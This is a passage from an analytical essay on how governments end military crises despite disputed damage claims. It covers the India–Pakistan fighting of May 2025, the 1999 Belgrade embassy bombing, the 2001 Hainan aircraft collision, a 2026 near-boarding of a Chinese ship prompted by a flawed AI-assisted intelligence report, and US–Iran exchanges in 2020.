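Outsiders already had better evidence. A Washington Post visual investigation published on May 9 found three crash sites in India, two in Kashmir and one in Punjab. It identified two of the aircraft as a Rafale and a Mirage 2000, neither of which Pakistan flies. Reuters had quoted local government sources on three crashes in Kashmir alone, and video of an alleged fourth site later spread on social media. Clary argues that a fighter that came down in India was presumably Indian, because neither air force seems to have sent a piloted aircraft across the border and India had not described any of the wrecks as Pakistani. He concludes that there is evidence for up to four Indian losses.

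Unlike the F-16 that India claimed to have shot down in 2019, these jets left wrecks with recognizable parts, on the side of the border where Pakistan said they would be. It is much less clear what brought them down. American officials told Reuters that a Chinese-made J-10 fighter had shot down at least two. A retired Indian general thought ground-launched missiles were more likely, and Clary does not rule out friendly fire, which had brought down the Indian helicopter in 2019.

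India's restraint may have contributed to its losses. An air force that expects resistance would normally attack the enemy's radars and missile batteries first. India had decided to hit only sites linked to militants, and attacking air defenses might have killed soldiers and undercut the message that it was targeting only militants. Its pilots therefore faced air defenses that India had not tried to suppress.

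The clash could have ended that morning, because each side had a success to advertise. India had shown that it could strike deep inside Pakistan, and Pakistan had shown that India would lose expensive aircraft in such strikes. Pakistan's success was among the best documented of the conflict, but its leaders apparently decided that this success was not enough to deter the next Indian attack, and they kept fighting.

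### Two nights of drones

India said Pakistan attacked fifteen places in northern and western India with drones and missiles on the night of May 7 to 8. The attacks continued the following night. India reported several hundred attempts to test its air defenses and gather intelligence, and said they did very little damage.

Pakistan's military denied the attacks until the last night of the conflict. Clary finds the denial hard to believe. Videos and eyewitness accounts show Indian guns and missiles firing at something on both nights, and debris turned up later. However, he found no pictures of drone wreckage taken on the mornings of May 8 or 9. Indian newspapers later described most of the drones as crude machines, which may have been used to clutter radar screens while better drones looked for India's air defense batteries. Satellite images support India's claim that the drones did little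 harm.

India answered on the morning of May 8 by sending Israeli-made attack drones against Pakistani air defenses. It called this a response "in the same domain, with the same intensity" and said it had neutralized a radar in Lahore. Pakistan's account partly agreed with India's, acknowledging that one attack had injured four soldiers and partly damaged some equipment. Pakistan also said a civilian had died elsewhere.

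Pakistan's denial made the situation worse. The army's denial in 2016 had spared it from having to respond. In 2025 it denied its own attack, so the Pakistani public saw India's response as an unprovoked assault on the country's two largest cities, Karachi and Lahore. The military spokesman said India had "lost the plot". Some members of the Pakistani elite complained privately that the government should have hit back the night before. By then it probably had, but it could not take credit, and the pressure to retaliate grew. Even Pakistanis who believed India's version might have thought that drones over Lahore were a disproportionate response to drones over smaller Indian towns.

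A similar exchange followed that night. India said it had sent drones against four air-defense sites and destroyed another radar. Pakistan said it had shot down 48 drones between the evening of May 8 and midday on May 9. There is less evidence for this second Indian attack than for the first.

Nobody could inspect the few pieces of equipment in these claims, and Pakistan could play down the damage to the sites at home. But every radar that stopped working helped the Indian air force by leaving Pakistan less able to resist a bigger strike. That lost capability would matter two nights later, whether or not anyone admitted it.

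Meanwhile the two armies shelled each other across the Line of Control, where a ceasefire had held since 2021. They used mortars, artillery and occasionally tanks, and fired on villages, as they had in earlier years. Clary estimates from press reports and conversations with journalists that more than 50 people died there. They may have been the majority of all those killed. These deaths seem to have had less political effect than the jets and missiles. Kashmir had seen this kind of fighting for decades, so neither government had to explain it as something new.

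### Washington changes its mind

On May 8 Vice President J. D. Vance said he hoped the conflict would not turn into a regional or nuclear war, but he also called it "fundamentally none of our business". The next day he told Modi by phone that the United States saw a high probability of dramatic escalation over the weekend, according to American officials who spoke to CNN.

It is still unclear what had changed. CNN reported "alarming intelligence" without saying what it was. Clary points out that Vance called at about 9:30 p.m. Indian time on May 9, before that night's heavy strikes and before Pakistan said anything in public about its nuclear command, so neither can have prompted the call. Washington may have seen Pakistan preparing ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, but it had seen such missiles used in several recent wars without much alarm. It may instead have seen a change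 in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear weapons, a possibility Clary raises without direct evidence.

Around the time of Vance's call, Pakistan's military spokesman was rejecting appeals for calm. "With the damages India did on our side, they should take a hit," he said.

### The night of the air bases

Shortly after midnight on May 10, Indian air defenses appear to have intercepted something near Sirsa, about 130 kilometers inside India. Indian news reports identified it as a Fatah-II, a Pakistani ballistic missile. India later said that Pakistan had begun attacking its air bases in Punjab with fast missiles after 1:40 a.m. At about 2:15 a.m. Indian time, Pakistan's spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that all landed in India. No evidence supports this claim. Clary suggests that either the spokesman was creating a pretext for launches Pakistan had already decided on, or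 Pakistan had misread signs of a real incoming Indian attack.

That attack came about 45 minutes later. Indian missiles hit the Nur Khan air base, next to the garrison city of Rawalpindi, and the blasts woke people in Islamabad. India named eleven targets that night: seven air bases, a base for command or drone operations at Murid, and three radar sites. Indian Air Marshal A. K. Bharti said afterwards that the leadership had wanted to "strike where it would hurt".

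India had learned from the ridicule after Balakot, when it kept its pictures of the damage to itself. This time the air force published satellite images of nine of the eleven sites, all except Rafiqui air base and Murid. Commercial satellite images confirmed attacks at most of the air bases India had named. Clary knew of none that confirmed damage at Rafiqui or at any of the three radar sites. Pakistan also specifically claimed to have defended Rafiqui, so the strike there may have failed.

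The images show that India's strikes were extensive but their effect was limited. Missiles cratered runways at Sargodha and Rahim Yar Khan, and repairs at Sargodha were visible by May 11. Elsewhere, missiles hit large hangars that could have held aircraft, though there is no clear evidence that any were inside. Jeffrey Lewis, who had examined the images of Balakot, told The Washington Post that the bases had "suffered some damage, but not of the sort that would disable them".

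People still dispute what was inside one of those hangars, at Bholari. Indian social media users concluded that the strike there had destroyed an Erieye, a Swedish-made aircraft that carries a large radar and directs other jets. They relied mainly on an interview with a Pakistani air marshal who had retired about twenty years earlier. Outsiders could not verify the claim, because their only good source was a photograph of the broken roof, which was not enough to establish what had been under it.

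A second, more dangerous rumor held that India had hit a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha. It rested mainly on a false story about a radiation leak and on unclear videos, at least one of which came from another conflict. The Indian air force denied the strike. It did hit the Nur Khan base, which shares a large military compound with the offices that plan for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, but those offices are more than a kilometer from the base. It is unclear whether Pakistan's generals saw the Nur Khan strike as a threat to those offices.

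Pakistan said that its missiles and drones had caused major damage at 15 Indian air bases and had destroyed part of a Russian-made S-400 air-defense system at Adampur. India admitted limited damage at four places. Clary found no photograph or satellite image of serious damage at any of them, only an ambiguous picture of one building at Udhampur.

A small drone's warhead may leave no mark that a satellite can see, so a lack of pictures proves little about drone strikes. But Pakistan's Fatah missiles carry warheads comparable to those India used, and India's left damage that was visible in commercial satellite images. If several Fatahs had hit Indian air bases, similar damage should have shown up. Clary concludes that most or all of them probably missed or were intercepted. He also points out that any damage India suffered must have been small enough for its government to keep quiet, whereas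 Pakistan could not have hidden the damage at its bases. This limits how large India's losses on the ground could have been, even though nobody outside the country has a list of them.

### How the shooting stopped

The ceasefire took less than half a day to arrange. The times below are all Indian time, and some come only from Indian officials.

| May 10 | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 3:00 a.m. | India hits Nur Khan |
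| 8:00 a.m. | Pakistan's military says the prime minister has called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls nuclear weapons |
| By 8:30 a.m. | Secretary of State Marco Rubio has spoken to Asim Munir, Pakistan's army chief |
| 9:15 a.m. | Pakistan's head of military operations rings his Indian counterpart on the hotline and gets no answer |
| About 11:00 a.m. | Pakistan's defense minister says there is no such meeting; India says it will not escalate if Pakistan doesn't |
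| About 11:30 a.m. | The State Department reports a call between Rubio and India's foreign minister |
| 1:15 p.m. | The two heads of military operations speak briefly |
| 3:30 p.m. | They agree to a ceasefire |
| 5:25 p.m. | President Trump announces it |
| About 6:00 p.m. | India confirms it |

Munir, who as intelligence chief had taken Doval's threatening call in 2019, seems to have agreed to pursue a ceasefire during the call with Rubio or soon after it. The American summary of the call offered Pakistan "U.S. assistance in starting constructive talks". This mattered to Pakistan because India has insisted since 1972 on settling their disputes without outsiders, while Pakistan has long wanted them involved.

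Clary notes how early this was. Pakistan had fired its last missiles only hours before, and its generals probably had little idea what they had hit, because a proper damage assessment takes longer. They may have thought that firing was enough. India had visible evidence of its own success, and Clary thinks it may have considered continuing. It apparently judged that more strikes were not worth the losses and danger of a longer crisis. The night had been so confused that either government could have claimed it was its turn to strike, so both had an excuse to continue.

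Uncertainty about who had asked to stop also suited both sides. Indian officials could point out that the Pakistani general had called the hotline and that, when he did not get through, Pakistan had made a second request through its mission in New Delhi. But Rubio may have presented the ceasefire to Pakistan as an Indian proposal. He could have done so honestly, since India had said from the start that it would respond only to further Pakistani attacks. If he did, each army could believe that the other had asked first.

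Trump complicated this by taking the credit. He announced that the two countries had agreed to a "FULL AND IMMEDIATE CEASEFIRE" after a night of American mediation, and Rubio added that they would hold talks on a broad set of issues at a neutral site. India denied agreeing to the issues or the site. It also denied Trump's later statement that he had used trade to induce them to stop, and its foreign secretary told a parliamentary committee that the two countries had agreed to the ceasefire between themselves.

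The Americans may have known the denial was coming. Clary recalls that in 1968 the United States signed an apology to free the crew of the USS *Pueblo*, a spy ship that North Korea had seized, and repudiated it at the same time, so each government got the text it needed. There is no proof of such an arrangement in 2025, and a misunderstanding between two parties talking through a third would look much the same.

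### A success for each side

Both governments immediately declared victory. Indian officials said the "force of Indian arms" had compelled Pakistan to stop. Pakistan said it had established a new "redline of strategic conventional deterrence", meaning that its non-nuclear forces would now be enough to deter an Indian attack. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi told Indians that any talks with Pakistan would cover only terrorism and Pakistani-held Kashmir, which ruled out the broad agenda Rubio had announced.

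The essay in South Asian Voices offers an explanation of how both claims of victory could survive. In 2025, unlike in 2016 or 2019, each side had a whole phase of the fighting to point to, so neither had to invent its main success. Pakistan emphasized the first night and the Indian jets, while India emphasized the last night and the Pakistani air bases.

After Balakot, India's claim needed people to doubt the satellite pictures. In 2025 both sides' victory claims rested at least partly on facts that good evidence supported. Indian missiles had hit air bases across Pakistan, and Pakistani forces had shot down modern Indian fighters. Doubt still helped both sides a little, because India avoided saying how many jets it had lost and Pakistan kept claiming damage at Indian bases that nobody could see.

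The air-base strikes also show how a verified result can suit both sides. The craters gave India the proof it needed that it could hit the targets it chose, while a runway under repair the next day helped Pakistan show what it needed to, that it had not lost its air force. Pakistan would have found it much harder to stop that morning if the same strikes had burned twenty fighters on the ground and satellite images had shown it.

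The order of events probably mattered too. India suffered its embarrassing loss at the beginning and had three days to follow it with a success. If it had struck the air bases first and lost the jets last, Modi would have had to accept a ceasefire within hours of losing his best aircraft. According to the essay, the outcome "may not be replicable in all future conflicts", because a government cannot plan for its losses to come before its successes.

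But the essay also claims that the stories of victory made de-escalation possible. Its evidence is the two governments' public statements, which show that the stories existed and were compatible with stopping, but not that they caused either side to stop. The events of May 7 fit this claim poorly, because by that morning both sides already had a real success and Pakistan chose to continue. The order of events also suited Pakistan much less than India. Pakistan's most successful night was three days old when it agreed to stop, and it had just taken the heaviest blows of the conflict. It could still point to the last night's salvo, and in the first hours nobody could prove how little that had achieved.

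Throughout the fighting, both governments described their actions as both forceful and restrained. India stressed that its operation was entirely conventional, and Pakistan called its replies "measured, proportionate and responsible". With such language, each government could assure its public that the armed forces were hitting hard, and assure foreign governments that things were under control. It also committed neither leader to a goal he might fail to reach. Modi had not promised to destroy Pakistan's air force, so nobody could accuse him of failing to do it.

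### India admits losses

The evidence kept changing after the ceasefire, mostly about India's losses. On May 31, three weeks after the fighting, General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, acknowledged for the first time that India had lost aircraft, but would not say how many. In an interview at a security conference in Singapore, he argued that the number mattered less than why the jets had gone down and how the air force had changed its tactics afterwards. He rejected Pakistan's figure of six as completely wrong, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *印度不肯公布战损，英国报告：印军“阵风”又少3架* (2026). France's top general, Thierry Burkhard, later confirmed the loss of one Rafale.

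Chauhan's account suited a domestic audience. He presented the loss as a lesson the air force had already learned, and the May 10 strikes on air bases could serve as proof. The same admission would have been far more damaging three weeks earlier, when India had no success to set against the loss. A year and a half later, India had not issued a full list of its losses.

In the meantime other people supplied numbers.

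| When | Who | Indian aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|
| May 7, 2025 | Pakistan's military | five, including three Rafales |
| May 8 | US officials, to Reuters | at least two |
| Mid-May | Pakistan | six |
| May 28 | Clary | evidence for up to four |
| May 31 | Chauhan | some, but not six |
| August | Trump | seven jets, without saying whose |
| June 2026 | Indian defence officials | no Rafales |

The American figure rose from at least two to seven within three months. Trump's number deserves little weight. He told reporters that "they already shot down seven jets" while saying he had stopped a war that was about to turn nuclear, and a higher number makes his intervention sound more important. He may also have been adding up both sides' losses. The officials who spoke to Reuters were anonymous, but they described a specific engagement and a specific type of Pakistani aircraft.

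Within two days of the ceasefire, India also said that it had shot down Pakistani jets. An Indian journalist close to the government later reported that the S-400 had hit at least one. Clary calls the official claim plausible but unsupported. Any downed Pakistani jet would probably have fallen inside Pakistan, which could have hidden the wreckage. When Clary wrote, no investigation had produced pictures of such a wreck comparable to those of the wrecks in India.

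In June 2026 the Indian air force published a tender for five months of maintenance on its Rafales. IANS's *'Disinformation debunked'* (2026) reports that the tender covered all 36 that India had bought, and that defence officials presented this as proof that Pakistan had not shot any down. The agency adds that the tender would have covered fewer aircraft if India had lost any.

The tender is weak proof because the air force wrote it while under pressure over this question. It specifies about 2,250 flying hours, roughly 62 per aircraft for a fleet of 36 or 70 for a fleet of 32. Either is believable for five months, so the fleet's size cannot be inferred from the hours. India almost certainly lost at least one Rafale. The Washington Post identified a wreck as a Rafale, and the French general's account also contradicts the tender, even though his country built the aircraft and has strong commercial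 reasons to protect its reputation.

### Six names on a wall

Later that month the government inscribed the National War Memorial in New Delhi with the names of six servicemen who had died in Operation Sindoor, more than thirteen months earlier. The Hitavada's *‘Op Sindoor’: Identities of 6 soldiers who made supreme sacrifice made public* (2026) reports that five were soldiers and one was an air force sergeant, and that this was the first time the government had made their identities public.

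The names caused trouble because the opposition Congress party understood Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, to have said that no Indian soldiers had died when parliament debated the operation in July 2025. Pawan Khera, a Congress leader, said that Singh either had not known about six deaths in his own forces or had known and misled parliament, according to The New Indian Express' *'Unaware of martyrs or misled Parliament?'* (2026). Khera also said that the government had denied the families the openness they had a right to expect.

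The ministry replied that Congress had ignored the context. It said Singh had been answering false stories about dead Indian pilots and had not been talking about all military deaths, according to The Week's *'Full context ignored'* (2026). Congress's general secretary, K. C. Venugopal, still asked the speaker of the lower house on June 30 to open proceedings against Singh for misleading the house, according to IANS's *Venugopal demands privilege motion against Defence Minister Singh over 'Op Sindoor' remarks* (2026).

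The opposition attacked the government for hiding six military deaths, but did not claim that they should have made India's operation look like a defeat in May 2025, and they would not have. Leaders who end a conflict by staying silent about losses can face this kind of criticism, which in this case came too late to affect the fighting. The disclosure of the names caused more trouble than the late admission about the helicopter in 2019, perhaps because Singh had made a statement in parliament that his opponents could replay.

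The list also bears on Pakistan's claim to have hit the S-400 at Adampur. Days after the ceasefire, an Indian newspaper reported that a village in the state of Bihar had buried a soldier named Rambabu Singh as a fallen hero. The state government then said he had died in a road accident. The confusion encouraged speculation that he had been serving with the S-400, and Clary cites the conflicting obituaries as almost the only support for Pakistan's claim. Singh is not among the six soldiers named, which fits the state government's account, but the list comes from the same authorities who had withheld those six names for a year.

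### Counting aircraft from a distance

On November 10, 2026, FlightGlobal, a British aviation publication, released its annual directory of the world's air forces. It listed 32 Rafales in active Indian service, down from 35 in the previous edition. India says it has all 36. In Pakistan, The Express Tribune presented the new figure as a sign that India had lost four Rafales. India's defence ministry objected that the air force had not supplied the number, and it again cited the June tender.

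The directory is poorly suited to this purpose. Its figures come from a commercial database that relies mainly on sightings, flight tracking and public documents, according to 观察者网. FlightGlobal gave no reason for removing the three aircraft. A fighter that nobody has spotted for a long time may no longer exist, or it may be in a hangar waiting for parts.

The numbers don't fit Pakistan's account especially well either. Pakistan claimed to have shot down three Rafales, but four are missing from the list, so even if the claim were entirely true, the fourth would need another explanation. The earlier figure of 35 matched the one Rafale loss that French officials had confirmed, but that may be coincidence.

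The same directory cut Pakistan's fleet of Erieyes from nine to seven, which revived the argument about the hangar at Bholari. As evidence, this cut has the same weakness as the Rafale reduction, since an aircraft can leave a list for many reasons. Outlook India's *India's Rafales At 32, Pakistan's Erieyes At 7* (2026) reported both reductions. The Express Tribune's report, published eighteen months after Chauhan admitted that India had lost aircraft, covered only the Rafales and said that New Delhi had repeatedly denied losing any aircraft.

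## The United States and China: the 1999 embassy bombing and the 2001 aircraft collision

The United States and China, also nuclear powers, have twice had to settle a crisis in which nobody could deny the harm. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. In 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island, and the fighter's pilot died. The two governments argued instead about whether the bombing was deliberate and who caused the collision.

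### The wrong building in Belgrade

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo. Around midnight on May 7, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy, which the crew believed was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. The bombs killed Shao Yunhuan of the Xinhua news agency, Xu Xinghu of the newspaper *Guangming Daily*, and Xu's wife, Zhu Ying.

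China called the UN Security Council into session within hours of the bombing. Its ambassador reported three missiles, two dead and two missing, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest over Attack* (1999). Both governments later settled on five bombs and three dead. Counts of the injured, which were never the subject of the dispute, still vary from 20 in the first American report to 27 in Dumbaugh's *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (2000), a briefing for the US Congress.

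In June President Clinton sent Thomas Pickering, a senior State Department official, to Beijing to explain the bombing. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, blamed three failures in a row. The CIA had the procurement agency's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates, and none of the three maps in use marked the building. An intelligence officer therefore estimated where number 2 should be. The officer drew parallel lines to Bulevar Umetnosti from three landmarks with known addresses about a mile to the east, and wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets. The estimate fell on the embassy, about 300 meters from the agency's headquarters.

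The second failure was that the databases still listed the embassy at its pre-1996 address in Old Belgrade. The list of buildings that NATO must not hit contained the same mistake. The third was that reviewers assessed the target's military value and the risk to its neighbors but did not check whether the location was right. One intelligence officer suspected that the target was not the procurement agency, but after a series of missed phone calls, he was still checking when the bombs fell.

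Accurate bombs very probably missed at Balakot, but in Belgrade they hit exactly where the Americans had aimed them, which made it harder to believe that the bombing was a mistake. Pickering admitted that the embassy's address was in the phone book and that American diplomats must have visited it. China's foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, told him that the Chinese government and people could not accept that the bombing was a mistake, according to CBS News' *Envoy Fails To Soothe Beijing*. The Independent reported that state television ran a 15-minute rebuttal of the American findings.

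The American account is still the more likely one. It describes incompetence in embarrassing detail, and a deliberate attack is hard to explain when Washington needed China's support in the Security Council to settle the Kosovo war. But the account came from the accused government, and China could not inspect the databases itself. A country hit by an air strike controls the site, as Pakistan did at Balakot, but the attacker controls the evidence about intent, so even a truthful explanation may persuade only those who already trust the attacker.

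### Protests, apologies and payments

Crowds in Beijing and other cities attacked American diplomatic buildings with rocks, paintballs and firebombs. Hu Jintao, then China's vice president, said on television that the government "firmly supports and protects" lawful protest. On May 10 China demanded a public apology, a full investigation, a published report and severe punishment for the perpetrators. China also suspended high-level military exchanges and the dialogue on human rights, and postponed talks on arms control, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*. China could reverse all these steps later, and none involved force.

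Clinton apologized several times, including by phone to President Jiang Zemin on May 14. In O'Neill's terms this was an apology, not just an expression of regret, though Washington denied that anyone had meant to hit the embassy.

The governments then agreed on compensation but did not resolve whether the bombing was deliberate. They agreed in July on a payment for the dead and injured, and in December on payments for damaged property. Washington would pay for the embassy building only if China paid for the damage that demonstrators had done to American missions, according to Time's *U.S. to Bombing Victims*. The two governments described the payments differently.

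| Payment | American description | Chinese description |
|---|---|---|
| $4.5 million for the dead and injured | a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to the injured and the families of the dead | compensation to the Chinese government, which passed it on |
| $28 million for the embassy | a sum for which the administration would seek funding from Congress | a sum the US government "should pay" |
| $2.87 million for American missions in China | compensation for damage by "rioting crowds" | absent from the foreign ministry's history of the affair |

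Pickering had offered the first payment "ex gratia", meaning as a favor, without admitting a legal duty to pay. China could call the same money compensation, which suggests a debt. In USINFO's *State Legal Adviser on PRC Embassy Bombing Compensation* (1999), the State Department's lawyer, David Andrews, said the property figures reflected what both sides considered fair. The Chinese ministry's history mentions the American payment for the bombing but omits China's payment for the damage done by Chinese rioters.

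By the time of that deal, China had not received everything it had asked for. CIA director George Tenet told a congressional committee in July that no single person or organization had caused the mistake, though he was still assessing individual responsibility, according to *CIA Director Tenet on Accidental Bombing of China Embassy*. In December China was still pressing demands, and The Irish Times' *US to pay $28m compensation to China for bombing embassy* called the deal "not quite the end of the affair".

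China publicly refused to treat the bombing as an accident, which might have forced it to explain why it wasn't retaliating. But when its foreign ministry called the US explanation "anything but convincing", it didn't say who had ordered the attack. One theory popular in China was that a few people in the US government had conspired to wreck relations. Pickering said there was no evidence for this, but such theories allowed China to demand punishment for the perpetrators without accusing Clinton of an act of war.

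This reading is based on the wording, and China's restraint has simpler explanations. China was much weaker than the United States in 1999, the bombing happened in Europe, and Chinese and American forces were not facing each other anywhere. China might well have restrained itself in the same way if it had known the truth about the bombing for certain.

### The collision off Hainan

On April 1, 2001, a US Navy EP-3, a propeller plane that collects electronic signals, collided with a Chinese F-8 fighter over the South China Sea. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, was lost. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan without permission, and China detained its crew of 24.

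American officials said the fighter had clipped their plane in international airspace, while China said the American plane had rammed the fighter. Neither government disputed that the Chinese pilot had died and his fighter was lost, but each blamed the other. They could not postpone the argument while China held the American crew.

The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, had trouble reaching the Chinese government in the first hours. He asked for a meeting at about 8 a.m. on a Sunday but found nobody at the foreign ministry, which apparently had no office that worked around the clock. The embassy later heard that most senior leaders, including Jiang, had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day, according to ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), an oral history by American diplomats.

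By April 4 both governments had committed themselves in public. China wanted an apology, and the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, saw no reason to give one because "the United States did nothing wrong", according to USINFO's *White House Report on China, Wednesday, April 4, 2001* (2001). Under Fearon's model, each day of this public standoff would have made it harder for either leader to back down. The two governments needed a text that China could present as an apology and the United States could present as something less.

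### One letter, two readings

Prueher handed that text to Tang on the afternoon of April 11, after lower-level meetings that began in the morning, a State Department spokesman said in a briefing carried by CNN (2001). In *Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang*, Prueher (2001) asked Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss", and then wrote that the Americans were "very sorry" that the plane had entered China's airspace and landed without "verbal clearance".

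In the English text, the first "very sorry" is for a family's loss, which one can regret without having caused it. The second concedes that the plane lacked permission to land, though the letter adds that the "severely crippled" plane had followed international emergency procedures. Neither phrase covers the collision or the surveillance flight. On the cause, the letter says only that "the full picture of what transpired is still unclear".

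Chinese official reports translated "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*, a formal phrase that can express deep regret or a deep apology. It is weaker than *daoqian*, the ordinary word for the apology China had demanded, but a Chinese reader could easily take it as an apology. The English grammar limited what the United States was sorry for, and the translation made that limit less noticeable, because a reader who sees a government apologize after a collision will probably assume that it is apologizing for the collision.

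Washington described the letter differently. The White House announced that Prueher had delivered "a letter concerning this incident" and did not mention an apology or regret. The next day The Washington Times (2001) reported that President Bush had "stopped far short of the apology demanded by China". In Beijing, Tang said the crew could leave after "completing the necessary procedures", according to a Xinhua report quoted in the NZ Herald. That made the release sound like an administrative decision by China rather than a concession to American pressure. The crew flew out on April 12.

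The letter let China free the crew without either government changing its position on who was at fault. When officials met in Beijing a week after the letter, the Chinese delegation still said the American plane had caused the collision and Wang's death, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Sino-US negotiation on the Air-collision Incident* (2001). Tang's own account, *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009), makes "no concession whatsoever" to the American view, according to the introduction to its English translation.

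The 2001 letter is better evidence that ambiguity can help end a crisis than anything in the India–Pakistan clashes. Nobody can show that doubt about the damage at Balakot made Modi stop. In 2001 the American and Chinese governments negotiated over the letter's wording, and China agreed to release the crew on the day it received the letter. China had other reasons to settle, including its pending entry to the World Trade Organization and its bid for the 2008 Olympics, but these don't explain why the two sides worked so hard on the wording. However, the ambiguity that helped was in the apology, not in the damage.

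### Accidents and attacks

Both settlements relied on Washington's claim that it had not meant to cause harm. In 1999 it could apologize because it said it had bombed the wrong building, and in 2001 it could express regret over a death that it said was not its fault. A government that strikes on purpose and wants credit for it at home can do neither, and India never expressed regret to Pakistan over its strike on Balakot.

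Neither incident greatly reduced China's power. It lost part of an embassy and one fighter, and it could treat both losses as insults, which are traditionally remedied with apologies and money. The EP-3 and its secret equipment probably mattered more to the United States, but China obtained them through an emergency landing, not an attack. The proposed strikes on Chinese data centers would be deliberate attacks on something China considers strategically important, and an apology would not restore the lost capability.

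### A boarding that never happened

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. That September, Lillis and Cohen revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026) that the report was false. An analyst had used an AI chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified the material. Aircraft were already in the air when a closer review exposed the error, according to the summary of CNN's account in Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026).

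The mistake resembles the one in Belgrade, except that this time a review caught it. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle (2026) agreed in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. That may be too strong, since in 2001 a pilot died and China held 24 Americans, yet the crisis ended in eleven days. A boarding during a war might have been harder to contain, but it would not inevitably have led to fighting.

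Neither government seems to have wanted a quarrel over the ship. US Central Command did not immediately comment on the report, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Feng's article, in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quoted analysts who called for cooperation on AI safety. On September 24, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, a Chinese military spokesman was asked about relations between the two armed forces. He said China wanted stable and healthy relations and did not mention the ship, according to China's Ministry of National Defense's *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). Because the Americans had called off the boarding, neither government had damage to explain or a crew to bring home, and both could let the matter drop.

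## The United States and Iran: retaliation played down and a nuclear program whose losses were disputed

Iran has no nuclear weapons, so its clashes with the United States are not clashes between nuclear powers. They are relevant here because in June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear program, a strategic technology program that Washington feared for what it might soon produce. That attack is closer to a strike on a rival's AI data centers than the bombing of a madrasa or the downing of a fighter jet is. All the governments involved claimed success and the fighting stopped within days, but a much larger war began eight months later. An earlier exchange, in January 2020, ended more cleanly.

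### January 2020: eighty dead or none

On January 3, 2020, an American drone in Baghdad killed Qassem Soleimani, who ran the foreign operations of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Five days later Iran fired 16 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Eleven landed at al-Asad, in the western desert, one landed near Irbil, and four failed. Iran was clearly responsible, since it fired from its own territory and claimed the attack at once.

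Iranians and Americans were told different things about casualties. Iranian state television claimed, without evidence, that the missiles had killed "at least 80 terrorist" American soldiers, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. President Trump told Americans, "We suffered no casualties," and said that damage to the bases was minimal, in remarks transcribed in USIP's *Iran Attack*. He said Iran "appears to be standing down" and announced new sanctions instead of more strikes.

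Iran had already signaled that its retaliation was over. While the Revolutionary Guards told Iranians of a "great victory", Foreign Minister Mohammad Javad Zarif tweeted that Iran "took & concluded proportionate measures in self-defense", as USIP recorded. Minutes later, Trump tweeted, "All is well!"

On January 17, 2020, the Pentagon said that 11 service members had gone abroad for treatment of concussion symptoms after Iran's strike. AP's *50 U.S. service members suffered brain injuries in Iran strike* (2020) reported that the count rose to 34 a week later and to 50 by January 28. By late February it had reached 110. Trump dismissed the first cases as "headaches", according to WHYY's *Iran launches missile attack on U.S. base in Qatar and Iraq*. One soldier told CBS News that his headaches felt like a hammer hitting his head "over and over and over", and his doctors have said the condition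 may last for the rest of his life. The military later approved 29 Purple Hearts, the medal for troops wounded by an enemy.

Garamone (2020), in *Joint Staff doctor explains TBI diagnosis procedures*, gives the official reason for the delay. Commanders looked for acute injuries that morning, saw that nobody had lost a limb or an eye, and told their superiors there were none. Testing for a brain injury can take two days, and many soldiers first try to endure the symptoms. The nearest MRI scanner was in Germany. This explanation is believable, but it doesn't excuse the president's remark about headaches. The US military let foreign news agencies into al-Asad five days after the attack, whereas Pakistan took six weeks to open the madrasa near Balakot. The visitors could film craters and wreckage but not the brain injuries, which were the worst harm.

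The late count probably did not change the American response, because officials seem to have been waiting to hear about deaths. General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said, "We had a plan to retaliate if Americans died," according to Stars and Stripes' *New footage shows Iran’s missile strike on US compound in Iraq*. He estimated that the missiles would have killed or wounded 100 to 150 Americans and destroyed 20 to 30 aircraft if he had not moved people and planes out beforehand. American intelligence had noticed, among other things, that Iran was buying commercial satellite images of the base. Iran also warned Iraq's prime minister that its response was imminent or already under way, but it did not name any locations.

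Whether Iran meant to kill anyone is still disputed. The commander of the Guards' missile force said the strikes "were not meant to cause fatalities". Crisis Group reported both his statement and the opposite view of General Mark Milley, then the top American officer. Milley based his view on how close the missiles had landed to people and equipment, according to the U.S. Army's *Joint Chiefs chairman*, but he called it a personal assessment, and analysts were still at work. The Iranian version is suspiciously convenient, because it let Iran tell its own people that it had killed 80 Americans while telling Washington that it had not tried to kill any.

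Disputed damage helped in January 2020, mainly on the Iranian side. Iran's leaders needed the strike to look heavy enough, and Iranians had no way to check American losses. Trump could stop because nobody had died, which his own officers could check. If McKenzie had left everyone in place, an Iranian statement that the strike was proportionate probably would not have held Trump back.

A few hours after the launches, an Iranian air-defense crew on alert for American retaliation shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran denied it for three days. As with the Indian helicopter at Budgam in 2019, the deaths came from a defender's missile that hit the wrong aircraft.

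### June 2025: the bombing and the announced reply

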